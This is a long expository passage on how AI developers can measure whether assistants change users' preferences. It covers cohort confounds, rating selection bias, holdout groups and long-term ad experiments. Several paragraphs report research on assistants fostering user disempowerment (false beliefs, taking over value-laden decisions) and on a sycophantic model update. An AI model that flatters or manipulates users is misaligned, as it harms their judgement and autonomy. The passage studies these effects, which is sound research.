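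Age, period and cohort effects can cancel completely. *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses* (2009) describes a hypothetical electorate in which each calendar year makes everyone 1% more likely to be a Democrat, each year of age makes people 1% more likely to be a Republican, and each cohort is 1% more Republican than the one born a year earlier. Surveys of these voters would show no trend.

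More data does not help, because the problem lies in how the three quantities are related. Rohrer points out that researchers who observed an entire population for life still could not separate the straight-line effects. They need an assumption from outside the data, and the most transparent way to make one is to state it as a range. In the worked example, the people who stayed shifted by 4 points, so a + p = 4. If a researcher assumes that the calendar trend was between −1 and +2 points, the effect of experience lies between 2 and 5. In *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects*, Rohrer applies this method, called bounding analysis, to Germans' attitudes towards working mothers.

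Sudden changes are easier to interpret than steady trends. If ratings jump in the same week for every cohort, the cause is probably something that happened that week, such as a new release. If they jump in users' second month of use, regardless of when they started, experience is the more likely cause. This reasoning works only if the effects are independent of one another, which may not be true for assistants, since a new release could affect experienced users and beginners differently.

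Tenure is also only a rough measure of exposure. Of two people who signed up on the same day, one may use the assistant hourly and the other may have tried it twice. Comparing such people offers a way around the problem, because their exposure differs while the sign-up date and the day of measurement are the same. But people who choose to use the assistant more may have differed from the start, as in Microsoft's homepage test.

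### Who leaves a rating

The examples so far assume that everyone in a group gives an opinion, but in ordinary use few people do. *WildFeedback* (2024) searched 148,715 conversations of more than one exchange from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, for remarks such as "thank you" or "revise it". About 12.8% contained any sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. Dissatisfaction appeared in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. This doesn't necessarily mean that most users were unhappy, because people have more reason to speak up when an answer is wrong.

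Ratings buttons have the same weakness. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a working system for which 34% of answers were satisfactory based on users' ratings, but 83% were satisfactory based on a corrected estimate. To test corrections against a known answer, they took a public dataset of responses scored by GPT-4, treated those scores as the truth, and simulated users who were more likely to rate some responses than others. The simple average of the ratings was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points.

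The best method was off by 4 to 13 points, but it needed rough advance knowledge of how often people click thumbs-up and how much more readily they click thumbs-down. Without that knowledge, similar methods were off by 22 to 33 points, because a poor model and a vocal group of dissatisfied users can produce identical ratings.

A tenure comparison can mislead because new and long-tenured users may differ in which answers they rate. Suppose both groups like 80% of the answers they receive. New users rate 1% of the answers they like and 4% of those they dislike. Long-tenured users also rate 1% of the answers they like, but only 2% of those they dislike, because they have learned that it's quicker to rephrase the request. For every 10,000 answers, new users leave 80 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down, a positive rate of 50%. Long-tenured users leave 80 and 40, a positive rate of 67%. Both groups are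 equally satisfied, so the 17-point gap comes only from their rating habits.

A developer can reduce this problem by asking randomly chosen users from each group to compare answers, instead of waiting for volunteers. Some will still decline, but the developer will know how many declined in each group.

### Anthropic's comparison of Claude users

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published one of the few large tenure comparisons for an AI assistant. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March 2026 edition of its Economic Index, uses conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026 to compare long-tenured users, defined as those who had signed up at least six months earlier, with everyone else. Anthropic reports that other definitions gave similar results.

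Long-tenured users were 7 percentage points more likely than new users to be using Claude for work, and they more often went back and forth with it instead of handing over a whole task. Personal matters made up 38% of conversations among people who had signed up a year earlier, compared with 44% among the newest users. The education needed to understand a user's request rose by almost a year for each additional year since sign-up.

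The main result was that long-tenured users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. To check whether this was because they brought easier tasks, Anthropic compared people within narrow categories of request, such as financial analysis and valuation of specific companies, and the difference fell to about 3 points. When Anthropic also accounted for the Claude model, the type of use and the country, the difference was about 4 points. Anthropic suggested that people may learn to get more out of Claude with practice.

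Claude, not the users, judged whether each conversation had succeeded. Anthropic (2026) explained in the January edition that it produces such measures by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts. A model's verdict can differ from a user's. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that language models resolved 9% to 32% more problems when they could use people's feedback, yet model judges often preferred the versions written without it. The Economic Index result therefore measures whether people's requests seemed to succeed, and gives little evidence of whether those people came to like different answers.

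The comparison also doesn't establish that practice caused the difference. Anthropic acknowledged that early users chose to join early and may, for example, be programmers. It also acknowledged survivorship bias, since people who stayed for a year may be those for whom Claude worked well, and the data excluded anyone who had signed up a year earlier and since left. The newcomers were also unusual, because the sample week overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users. The company noted that recent sign-ups included more casual users.

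Anthropic argued that its statistical controls rule out simple explanations of this kind, such as long-tenured users bringing different tasks. This is reasonable for differences between tasks, but the controls don't account for differences between people doing the same task. For example, half of the people who join to do financial analysis might succeed 70% of the time and the other half 50%, for an average of 60%. If 80% of the more successful half and 34% of the less successful half stay, the average among those who remain is 64%. Departures would then produce a 4-point difference even if nobody had learned anything. The controls could also hide some real learning, because people may learn from experience which tasks suit Claude and which model to choose.

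In its June edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that, among about 9,700 users surveyed, those who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their work. To check whether enthusiasts were simply more likely both to delegate and to be optimistic, the company adjusted for tenure, which it described as "a proxy for enthusiasm" because it distinguishes early from late adopters. The March edition had instead treated tenure as possible evidence of learning. Both interpretations are plausible, so a gap between tenure groups is hard to interpret.

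Evidence from ChatGPT is another reason for caution. The economist David Deming, who co-wrote the study *How People Use ChatGPT*, reported in his newsletter, forklightning, that most of the growth in non-work use came from people within existing sign-up cohorts changing what they did, and less from new kinds of users joining. On Claude, longer tenure went with less personal use, which might suggest that people turn more to work as they gain experience, but ChatGPT users moved the other way over time. The products and their users differ, but both findings could be true of a single assistant, because the Claude finding comes from comparing users on the same day and the ChatGPT finding from following them over time.

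### Trends and ratings in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers and academic colleagues, also examines whether users approve of behaviour that may be bad for them. The researchers looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", in which Claude might lead someone towards false beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or take over decisions that depend on their values, for instance by writing every message they send to a partner.

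The researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Conversations about high-risk subjects such as relationships became more common, but the rate also rose within those subjects, so the change in topics does not fully explain the increase.

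Sharma and colleagues could not determine the cause. The increase came around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it unfolded over several months, so they doubted that the new models were the only reason. People may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude as they used it more. More vulnerable people may have joined or started leaving ratings. As models improved, users may also have complained less about simple failures, which would make other kinds of conversation a larger share of the rated ones even if they were no more common overall.

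These explanations correspond to effects of date, tenure, sign-up date and selection into rating. The researchers examined conversations one at a time and did not follow individual users. Splitting the trend by sign-up cohort would narrow the possibilities. If the rate rose in the same month for every cohort, that would suggest the new models or some other event. If it rose after a similar period of use in each cohort, that would suggest growing familiarity. If each cohort's rate stayed steady but newer cohorts had higher rates, a change in the mix of users would be the likelier cause. The split would still not settle what caused the gradual part of the increase, or whether the kinds of users who leave ratings had changed.

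Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, except when they appeared to have already acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgments, often with signs of regret. They rated those conversations well below average. Ratings were above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they had not noticed anything wrong.

Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer. They may have wanted validation and firm instructions before they used Claude, or they may have come to like both by using it.

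## Long-running experiments: holdout groups

Tenure comparisons go wrong partly because people choose when to join. A holdout group avoids this because the developer randomly chooses who goes without a new model. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, note that many digital platforms already keep holdout groups to measure the combined long-term effect of many changes.

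### Drawing and keeping a holdout

Typically, a program turns each account's ID into an effectively random number and puts the account in the holdout if the number falls below a cut-off. The same ID always gives the same number, so users stay in the same group. The developer can apply this rule to existing accounts when the experiment starts and to each new account at sign-up. Every sign-up cohort then has its own holdout, so the developer can compare held-out and exposed users who joined in the same month. These users have the same tenure, sign-up month and measurement date, so the age-period-cohort problem doesn't arise.

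Random choice also balances traits that nobody records. In the earlier worked example, half of last year's joiners were type A, who at first pick the warmer answer 60% of the time, and half were type B, who at first pick it 40% of the time. If the developer had kept a random 1% of them on a terse model, about half of that 1% would have been type A. Both groups would have started out picking the warmer answer about 50% of the time, so the term for who joined would have been about zero.

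Suppose the developer shows both groups the same stored pairs of answers, since having each group rate its own model would measure only the total effect. If nobody had left, exposed users would pick the warmer answer 54% of the time and held-out users 50%, and the 4-point gap would be the effect of exposure.

### How departures undo the randomisation

Random assignment makes the groups alike only at the start. Over a year, a warm model may drive away people who dislike warmth, while a terse one drives away people who enjoy it. Suppose that 80% of type A and 40% of type B stay with the warm model, as before, and that the terse model keeps 40% of type A and 80% of type B. The users who remain would pick the warmer answer this often:

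exposed = (2/3 × 60%) + (1/3 × 40%) + 4 points = 57.3%

held out = (1/3 × 60%) + (2/3 × 40%) = 46.7%

The gap is 10.7 points, although exposure added only 4. The tenure comparison gave 11.3, so randomising helped very little in this case, because different kinds of users left each group over the year. Counting users would not reveal the problem, because 60% of each group remain.

As with a single cohort, comparing the remaining users with their own first-day answers would give the correct 4 points, unless people leave because of how the assistant changed them. The developer can also question people who have left, or calculate bounds on how far their missing answers could shift the result.

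### Facebook's users without advertisements

Facebook has run one of the longest publicly described holdouts. Since 2013 it has randomly assigned a small share of new accounts to a group that sees almost no ads. In 2022 the group made up 0.5% of 2.9 billion users, or about 14.5 million accounts. People in the group do not know they are in it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues, several of whom worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, used the no-ads group to find out whether years of advertising make Facebook less valuable to its users. In March and April 2022 they surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries, including 13,449 from that group. They asked each person whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a sum chosen at random from nine amounts between $5 and $100. To encourage truthful answers, they told people that the offer might be real. They paid a total of more than $14,400 to the 113 people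 who stayed off Facebook for the month.

The median user without ads wanted $31.95 to give up Facebook for a month, and the median user with ads wanted $31.04, a difference that was not statistically significant. But users with ads had spent 9.4% less time on Facebook in the week before the survey, perhaps because the ads led them to other sites. A developer that looked only at time spent would have concluded that ads made Facebook worse for users, even though users' own valuations showed no clear loss. A developer of an assistant could be misled in the same way if it measured people's preferences by the number of messages they send.

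Valuations could be similar even if people minded the ads at some point. They may have found them annoying at first and then got used to them, or useful offers may have made up for irrelevant ones. The holdout measures the net result of these effects over years.

Users leaving the two groups could also have affected the comparison. In slides that share the paper's title, Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the groups had similar tenure and conclude that unequal attrition is not a concern. But as the worked example shows, two groups can lose equal numbers of people and still have their make-up change in opposite ways. A large distortion seems unlikely, though, because the groups also matched on other characteristics and the researchers weighted the answers to represent all active users.

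The slides also show how a holdout can correct a tenure comparison. Among people with ads, the third with the longest tenure valued Facebook at $46.29 a month and the third with the shortest at $21.64, a gap of $24.65. The gap was $20.73 among people who had never had ads, so most of it has nothing to do with ads, and chance could easily produce the remaining $3.92.

Even this very large survey could reliably detect only a difference of $3.18 or more, about 10% of the typical valuation, and a subtle change in taste could be smaller.

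Holdouts need to run for a long time because people adjust slowly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the 21-month experiment at Pandora, in which listeners were three times as sensitive to the number of advertisements as a one-month test would have suggested.

### Twitter's users without a ranked timeline

In 2016 Twitter began using machine learning to choose and order the posts on its home page, which had previously shown posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. It kept a random 1% of accounts on the old arrangement as a holdout group and selected another 4% with the new one as a comparison group. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) reports that the assignment lasted for the life of the account and that Twitter also assigned new accounts at random as people created them. By 2020 the holdout group contained nearly 2 million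 daily active accounts.

The researchers counted how many people in each group saw posts by elected politicians between April and August 2020. In six of seven countries, ranking increased the reach of the main right-wing party more than that of the main left-wing party. In Canada, for example, ranking raised the reach of Conservative politicians' posts by 167% and that of Liberal politicians' posts by 43%. When the researchers compared individual politicians instead of parties, they found no significant link between party and amplification.

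These results concern what Twitter showed people (S in the earlier notation). Huszár and colleagues did not test whether four years of ranking had changed what people liked to read, although the holdout would have allowed them to.

Some users in the comparison group switched ranking off, but the researchers still counted them as having it. People who turn ranking off probably differ from those who leave it on, so moving these users to the other group or dropping them would bring back the selection bias that random assignment had removed. Because they stay in the comparison group, the comparison slightly understates the effect of ranking itself.

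The experiment also shows how hard it is to withhold a feature completely. People in the holdout still received personalised results in search, notifications and other parts of Twitter. They also saw posts shared by people with ranked timelines, so the researchers think their figures probably understate the effect of ranking. Twitter also kept changing its ranking system, partly in response to this experiment, so the other group did not receive one fixed treatment.

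### What a developer can withhold

An AI developer could withhold the whole assistant, a new version of it, or a single trait such as warmth. Each choice provides a different baseline for measuring induced preferences.

| Withheld | What held-out users have instead | Baseline for "native" |
|---|---|---|
| The whole assistant | Rival assistants, search engines, other people | None of this developer's models; no AI at all only for those who also avoid rivals |
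| The new version | The version before it | No use of the new version |
| Warmth | The same model with a plainer style | The same assistant without the warmth, which is narrower than the three earlier baselines |

To withhold the whole assistant, a developer could launch it in stages and invite people from a waiting list at random. Many of those still waiting would probably sign up with a rival, since they wanted an assistant. They would also have no answers to rate, so the developer would have to recruit and pay them to judge some.

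Withholding a version is technically simpler, because the developer only has to keep the old model running. However, versions differ in many ways at once. If users of version 2 come to prefer longer answers, the cause may be its style, or it may be that version 2 is right more often, which makes its long answers more worth reading. Effects also accumulate across releases. If one group stays on version 1 while others move through versions 2, 3 and 4, comparing them shows the combined effect of all three. To measure each version's effect separately, the developer needs to draw a new holdout group at each release.

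The clearest test of whether a warm assistant induces a taste for warmth is to give randomly chosen users a second model, trained or instructed to provide the same information in a plainer style. Changing only one trait is difficult. When Han and colleagues trained Meta's assistant to get more heart reactions, it became more cheerful but also said goodbye more often. The developer would need to check that the two models are equally accurate and that their answers are about as long. Otherwise, it might attribute a preference to warmth when something else caused it.

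### When the held-out group's model learns from everyone else

A holdout can fail even if every user stays in the assigned group, because the two groups' models may learn from the same feedback. Suppose the developer keeps 1% of users on a terse model but continues to update that model with ratings from all users. Exposed users now pick the warmer answer 60% of the time and held-out users 50% of the time. A reward model trained on everyone's choices would learn an average of

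(0.99 × 60%) + (0.01 × 50%) = 59.9%

Training would then shift the terse model towards the tastes of people who had used the warm one. As the terse model became warmer, its users would get the exposure the developer meant to withhold, and the gap between the groups would shrink.

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, studied this problem in software that recommends content. They use the term symbiosis bias for the error that arises when two algorithms under comparison learn from each other's data. For a test that gives each algorithm half of the users, a simple case of their model gives

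bias ≈ w × (g₀ − g₁)

where w measures how much one user's recommendations depend on other users' data, and g₀ and g₁ measure how useful the data from the old and new algorithms are for learning. If the old algorithm produces more useful data, the new one benefits from them during the test. It would lose that benefit once the company switched everyone over, so the test makes the new algorithm look better than it is.

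In simulations with 100 users and 1,000 items, Brennan and colleagues found that the bias could exaggerate how often people accepted an algorithm's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten. They also found signs of it in a real test on a large recommender, in which the company promoted recently published content in some countries but not in others. Among the countries without the promotion, those whose users shared the most interests with users in the countries that had it also began to watch more new content. The shared system had probably learned from the promotion which new items people liked. This is a correlation between countries, and the researchers do not treat it as rigorous proof.

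An obvious remedy is to train each group's model only on that group's feedback. But a model that learns from 1% of users will probably be worse than one that learns from the other 99%, and people may then prefer the second model's answers simply because they are better. Brennan and colleagues describe a fairer comparison, in which the developer draws two small groups of equal size, trains each group's model on its own data, and leaves all other users out of the analysis. Both models still learn from less data than they would in normal use. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025), which also analyses symbiosis bias, describes full separation as often infeasible.

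Another remedy is to assign whole clusters of similar users, such as countries, to one model or the other, so that less data passes between the groups. In the simulations, this reduced the bias less than separating the data did and made the estimates less precise, but it didn't leave either algorithm short of data.

For a study of preferences, the simplest solution is to freeze the held-out group's model, because a model that receives no updates cannot pick up anyone's preferences. But the frozen model falls further behind updated ones as the months pass, which puts the people using it at a growing disadvantage.

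Twitter avoided part of the problem by not training its ranking models on held-out users' data. But it routinely evaluated the models' predictions on those users and used the results to decide which features to launch. An AI developer could deliberately do something similar by checking each new reward model against held-out users' choices. The developer would then learn whether the reward model predicts the preferences of people whom the latest version of the AI has not influenced.

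### Held-out users who use AI elsewhere

A developer can withhold its own model but not its rivals'. Suppose a share c of the holdout uses another assistant that affects their tastes as much as the withheld one would have, and the rest use no AI. The holdout's average is then a mixture of exposed and unexposed people, and

measured gap = (1 − c) × true gap

If exposure truly adds 4 points and c is 0.6, the developer will measure a gap of only 1.6 points. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so detecting a gap 0.4 times as large with the same reliability takes 6.25 (1/0.4²) times as many people.

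Estimates of AI use in the United States vary widely. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) reports that 51% of adults did not use chatbots at all in February 2026. Edison Research's *Weekly Insights* (2026) puts weekly use alone at 52% that month, rising to 65% by May. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026), which covers an Epoch AI poll published in April, reports that 50% had used an AI service in the past week. Near-daily use is less common. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* (2026) reports that the share who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August. The table shows how a true gap of 4 points would change if c equalled some of these figures.

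| Share c exposed elsewhere | Basis for the figure | Measured gap | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody in the holdout uses AI | 4.0 points | 1× |
| 0.19 | Near-daily users, August 2026 (Edelman) | 3.2 points | 1.5× |
| 0.50 | Users in the past week, April 2026 (Ipsos) | 2.0 points | 4× |
| 0.60 | Illustration | 1.6 points | 6.25× |
| 0.65 | Weekly users, May 2026 (Edison Research) | 1.4 points | 8.2× |

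None of these surveys measures c directly. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a week is probably less affected than someone who uses it every day, which would make c lower than the weekly figures. But people who sign up for an assistant are more likely than the general public to use other assistants, and losing access to one may lead them to use the others more. For a holdout drawn from an assistant's own users, c could easily exceed 0.65.

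A developer that knows c can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by 1 − c. If the measured gap is 1.6 points and c is estimated at 0.6, this gives 4 points, but if c is really 0.5, the true gap is 3.2 points. Dividing also enlarges the random error by the same factor, so it does not reduce the number of people needed.

Whether a holdout group's use of a rival AI model counts as contamination depends on the baseline. It does if the developer wants to know what people would prefer without any AI. If the baseline is no use of this developer's models, correcting for rival use would be a mistake, because people would have turned to rivals in that counterfactual too. Access to the withheld model itself, for example through a second account or an employer's subscription, contaminates a holdout under any baseline. Random assignment by account ID cannot prevent this, since the developer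 may not know that two accounts belong to one person.

### AI wording in speech and writing

People who never use an assistant still read and hear language that AI has influenced. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026), an overview of research on language and AI, cites an estimate that authors used a language model on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. It also cites evidence that language models overuse certain words because of training on human feedback. If so, the choices of the people who gave that feedback have affected what many non-users read.

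Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for the same pattern in news. He gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of real sentences, compared its endings with the originals, and listed the words that the model overused most in each language. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became more common in news writing in 26 of the 34 languages, with an average rise of 15.1% across all 34. Comparison words, which the model used about as often as people did, became 4.5% less common. Some journalists may have written with AI, so the rise does not show that their own vocabulary changed, but their readers saw the words either way.

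Unscripted speech is better evidence of a change in people, because speakers cannot paste in a model's words. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation. They estimated how often people would have used a word without ChatGPT by combining data on other words whose use had followed the same trend before its release. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above this estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release. It later fell to 15% below the estimate, as people began to recognise the word as a sign of AI and newer models became available. Other words that ChatGPT favours, such as "meticulous" and "boast", stayed more common.

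*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), a smaller study of unscripted English, found a moderate rise in most AI-associated words but no significant rise in "delve". It did not estimate what would have happened without AI, and it suggests that the words may already have been gaining popularity and that models only amplified the trend. Yakura and colleagues' method addresses this objection, though the effect they found was also uneven. In sports podcasts, for example, "delve" declined slightly.

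Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment, with 496 participants, that comes close to measuring an induced preference. Each person played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot randomly assigned to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. When asked to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's on 63% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. A short conversation therefore shifted a small preference, at least for a few minutes. The experiment did not test whether the shift would last for weeks, or whether a liking for warmth or length would spread as easily as a word.

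A holdout cannot remove this indirect exposure, because held-out and exposed users listen to the same podcasts and read the same news. Any effect it has on their tastes occurs in both groups, so comparing them does not reveal it. A holdout therefore measures the effect of a person's own use in a world where most other people also use AI. Researchers can no longer run an experiment to find out what people would prefer if AI assistants did not exist.

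### People who refuse to go without AI

Another problem with withholding AI openly is that people may not want to work without it. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, randomly allowed or forbade AI on individual tasks by experienced open-source programmers, and found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. When it began a larger study that August, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI (METR, 2026).

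Some programmers declined to take part. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One did not finish any of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder, but it thinks the main reason for the difficulty was that programmers now expected more help from AI.

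The new results suggested that AI now saved time. Programmers from the first study took 18% less time on tasks with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, although both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR thinks they probably underestimate the time saved, because the people and tasks that would have benefited most were missing.

METR studied how fast people worked, but refusal to take part would probably bias a study of preferences in the same direction. The people who have grown fondest of warmth are likely to be among those least willing to give up a warm assistant. If they stay away, the remaining volunteers will show a smaller induced preference than users in general. METR also notes that assigning each person to work with or without AI for the whole study, as a holdout does, would make withheld tasks less of a problem but lead more people to refuse to take part.

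Facebook and Twitter did not have this difficulty because they held users out without asking them. But a held-out user who finds the old model frustrating can still leave, which adds to attrition, or use a rival alongside it, which adds to contamination. METR's plans include shorter and more intense experiments, possibly with higher pay. These would make it easier to find volunteers, but a short study may end before users' tastes have had time to change or existing ones to fade.

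### The cost and ethics of withholding improvements

A holdout costs the developer money, because it has to keep an old model running, repair it and support it. Held-out users go without a better product and may get worse answers to medical or legal questions, usually for the same price and without being told. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a December 2026 Chinese news item from DoNews based on a Bloomberg report. A holdout of 1% would contain 12 million of them. A study of preferences needs far fewer, and holding out one user in 10,000 would still give a group of 120,000.

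The case for withholding a new version from some users is strongest when nobody knows whether it is better. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 looked good in an A/B test, but users who didn't receive it would have been better off. Releasing a model to everyone is also an experiment on users, but one without a comparison group to reveal slow effects. The case for withholding weakens as evidence accumulates, because once a developer knows that the new version makes fewer serious mistakes, each further month of the experiment knowingly exposes people in the holdout to mistakes they could have avoided.

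Consent is hard to arrange because people who are told they have the older model may rate its answers lower for that reason, or leave. As a compromise, the developer can ask users to join long experiments in which they may receive different versions, then assign the volunteers at random without telling them which version they have. This makes the comparison fair among the volunteers, but they may not resemble other users, and METR's experience suggests that the most attached users would be the least likely to agree.

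Withholding one trait does much less harm, because held-out users get the same knowledge, abilities and security fixes as everyone else and miss only a change in style. It also measures only that trait's effect. It can still harm users if, for example, the new version's main improvement is that it flatters people less, because a holdout would leave some of them with a model that the developer already believes is bad for them. The developer should then end the experiment early, even though flattery's effect on people's tastes is one of the things it most wants to measure.

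## Experiments that equalise the present model and vary past exposure

When held-out users rate the old model and everyone else rates the new one, the difference in ratings reflects both how good the new model is and how it has changed people. Researchers can remove the first effect by having both groups use the same model on the day of measurement, so that the groups differ only in past exposure.

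Google's search advertising team developed the two standard designs of this kind. The team wanted to know whether people who see many poor ads gradually stop clicking on ads ("ads blindness") and whether good ads make people click more ("ads sightedness").

### The post-period

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe the simpler design. Call the existing system A and the changed one B. The experiment has three phases:

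1. In the pre-period, both groups receive A. A difference between them at this stage suggests a fault in the randomisation.
2. In the treatment period, which typically lasts about three months, one group receives B and the other stays on A.
3. In the post-period, both groups receive A again.

An A/A test compares two groups on the same system. Engineers usually run one to look for faults, because a difference between the groups means that something has gone wrong. After a long treatment period, researchers instead use the test to measure that difference.

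The team found it practically impossible to get the same information from a long A/B test by adjusting for everything else that changed. Learning effects are often much smaller than the immediate effect of B, so a slight change in the immediate effect can hide them. A post-period avoids this problem because nobody is receiving B any more.

Google returned everyone to A, but the developer of an assistant could instead move everyone to B, and the choice affects the result. If a warm model has given people a taste for warmth, they will rate the post-period model higher than the other group does if it is warm, and lower if it is terse.

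### Long-exposed against newly exposed users

A post-period gives no result until the treatment ends, so the team added a second experiment to follow learning as it happened. One fixed group receives B every day. Each day the system also draws a new random group from a large pool of users who otherwise receive A, and gives them B for that day only. Both groups use B on the same day, but the fixed group has had it for weeks and the new group has almost no experience of it.

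Google recognised users by cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser. It therefore calls the design cookie-cookie-day, because it compares a fixed set of cookies with a set drawn for one day. For a developer replacing a terse assistant with a warm one, the schedule would look like this:

| Group | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-exposed | Warm | Warm | Warm |
| Drawn on day 1 | Warm | Terse | Terse |
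| Drawn on day 2 | Terse | Warm | Terse |
| Drawn on day 90 | Terse | Terse | Warm |

On day 90 the developer compares the first row with the last. Exam season would raise both ratings equally.

One objection is that a study lasting months depends on people who keep their cookies, and they may be unusual. People who delete theirs leave the fixed group and return as apparently new users. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that ad quality reliably predicted the effects they measured, which would be a strange coincidence if the effects came from who keeps cookies. Assistants mostly identify people by their accounts, which last longer than cookies.

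Switching people for a single day can also distort their ratings. Li and Yu (2024), in *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments*, point out that moving users in and out of an experiment can disorient them. For someone halfway through a long piece of work, the assistant's manner would change overnight, and their rating would partly reflect surprise. Long-exposed users got over that surprise months ago, so the difference between the groups would reflect surprise as well as any change in taste. Giving the newly exposed group a few days with the model before asking for ratings would reduce the surprise but would also let some learning begin.

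Running the experiment for longer gives learning more time to develop but may add little precision, because the fixed group contains the same people every day. Li and Yu, who studied experiments at YouTube, give a formula for how the margin of error shrinks over T days:

margin after T days / margin after one day ≈ √(1/T + ρ(T − 1)/T)

Here ρ is the correlation between the same person's behaviour on different days. If ρ is 0.5, the margin stays above 71% of its first-day size however long the test runs. Across 500 YouTube experiments, two weeks of data narrowed the margin for the number of daily active users by only 24% on average, whereas enrolling new people every day would have narrowed it by about 73%. The formula assumes that the treatment's effect stays constant, so it is only a rough guide for a study of learning. Still, it suggests that a developer who needs a more precise answer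 should enrol more people before extending the test.

### What Google and LinkedIn learned about ads

Hohnhold and colleagues used the daily comparison to follow ten changes to how many ads Google showed and how it ranked them. In each case, people's readiness to click moved gradually towards a new level. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) traced these shifts to the quality of the ads that people had previously seen or clicked on, measured by the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they linked to. The effects were strong on phones, and Google cut the number of ads in mobile search by about 50% over two years. The team reports that the cut benefited both users and the business.

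In slides that later became an exhibit in a US antitrust case, Google (2023) described a set of changes called Melting Pot, which sharply reduced the number of ads by raising the minimum price for showing one. Revenue per search fell at first and recovered after several weeks, and total revenue recovered after several months, so a short A/B test would have counted against the change. People also seemed to search slightly more, by about 0.4%. According to the slides, blindness and sightedness (users learning to ignore or notice ads) usually take weeks to become visible.

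LinkedIn adapted the method to a product whose users log in. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, varied the minimum gap between ads in the mobile app's feed, which was normally six. About a million members had each experimental setting throughout. Another group of about 50 million normally had the standard gap but had a 0.42% chance of getting the experimental one. The researchers compared the two groups' click rates, counting only the larger group's visits with the experimental setting.

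Members who had long seen more ads clicked on them less readily than members seeing the same number for the first time, and those who had long seen fewer clicked more readily. These learning effects were much smaller than the immediate ones. Most had not levelled off after three months, partly because people who rarely visited LinkedIn adapted slowly. The effects may also be underestimates, because members still saw the usual number of ads when they used LinkedIn on a computer.

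An assistant might show the same pattern. Daily users could adapt within weeks while occasional users were still changing months later, so a test that stopped early would mainly record the daily users' response. The ad studies can't show how large the effects would be for an assistant. They also measured clicks rather than preferences, and someone who stops clicking on ads after a run of poor ones may still like a good ad as much as before.

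### How long learning takes

Hohnhold and colleagues found that a simple curve described the ten changes reasonably well:

learning after t days = α(1 − e^(−βt))

α is the final size of the effect and β is the speed at which people approach it. Munro and colleagues, whose model supplied the three effects described earlier, used a β of 0.025 a day in a simulation. At that speed, experiments of different lengths would capture these shares of the final effect:

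| Length of exposure | Share of the final effect |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 16% |
| 14 days | 30% |
| 40 days | 63% |
| 90 days | 89% |
| 180 days | 99% |

Nobody has established how quickly tastes in AI answers change. If the speed were similar, a typical one- or two-week A/B test would miss most of the change.

Researchers can fit the curve to a short experiment and extrapolate, but the early part of the curve is nearly straight, so very different final effects can fit the same data. Suppose the final effect is 10 points and β is 0.025. Learning will be 1.6 points after a week and 3.0 after two. With a final effect of 5 points and a β of 0.064, it would be 1.8 points after a week and 3.0 after two. An experimenter would need to detect a difference of 0.2 points at the end of the first week to tell whether the final effect was 5 points or 10. The curve also moves steadily towards one level,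 so it can't describe someone who comes to enjoy warmth and later tires of it.

The post-period has to be short because people keep learning during it. If they lose a taste as fast as they gained it, and β is 0.025, 70% of the difference between the groups will remain after two weeks, and the average difference over those two weeks will be about 84% of the difference on the first day.

### Estimating learning from an ordinary A/B test

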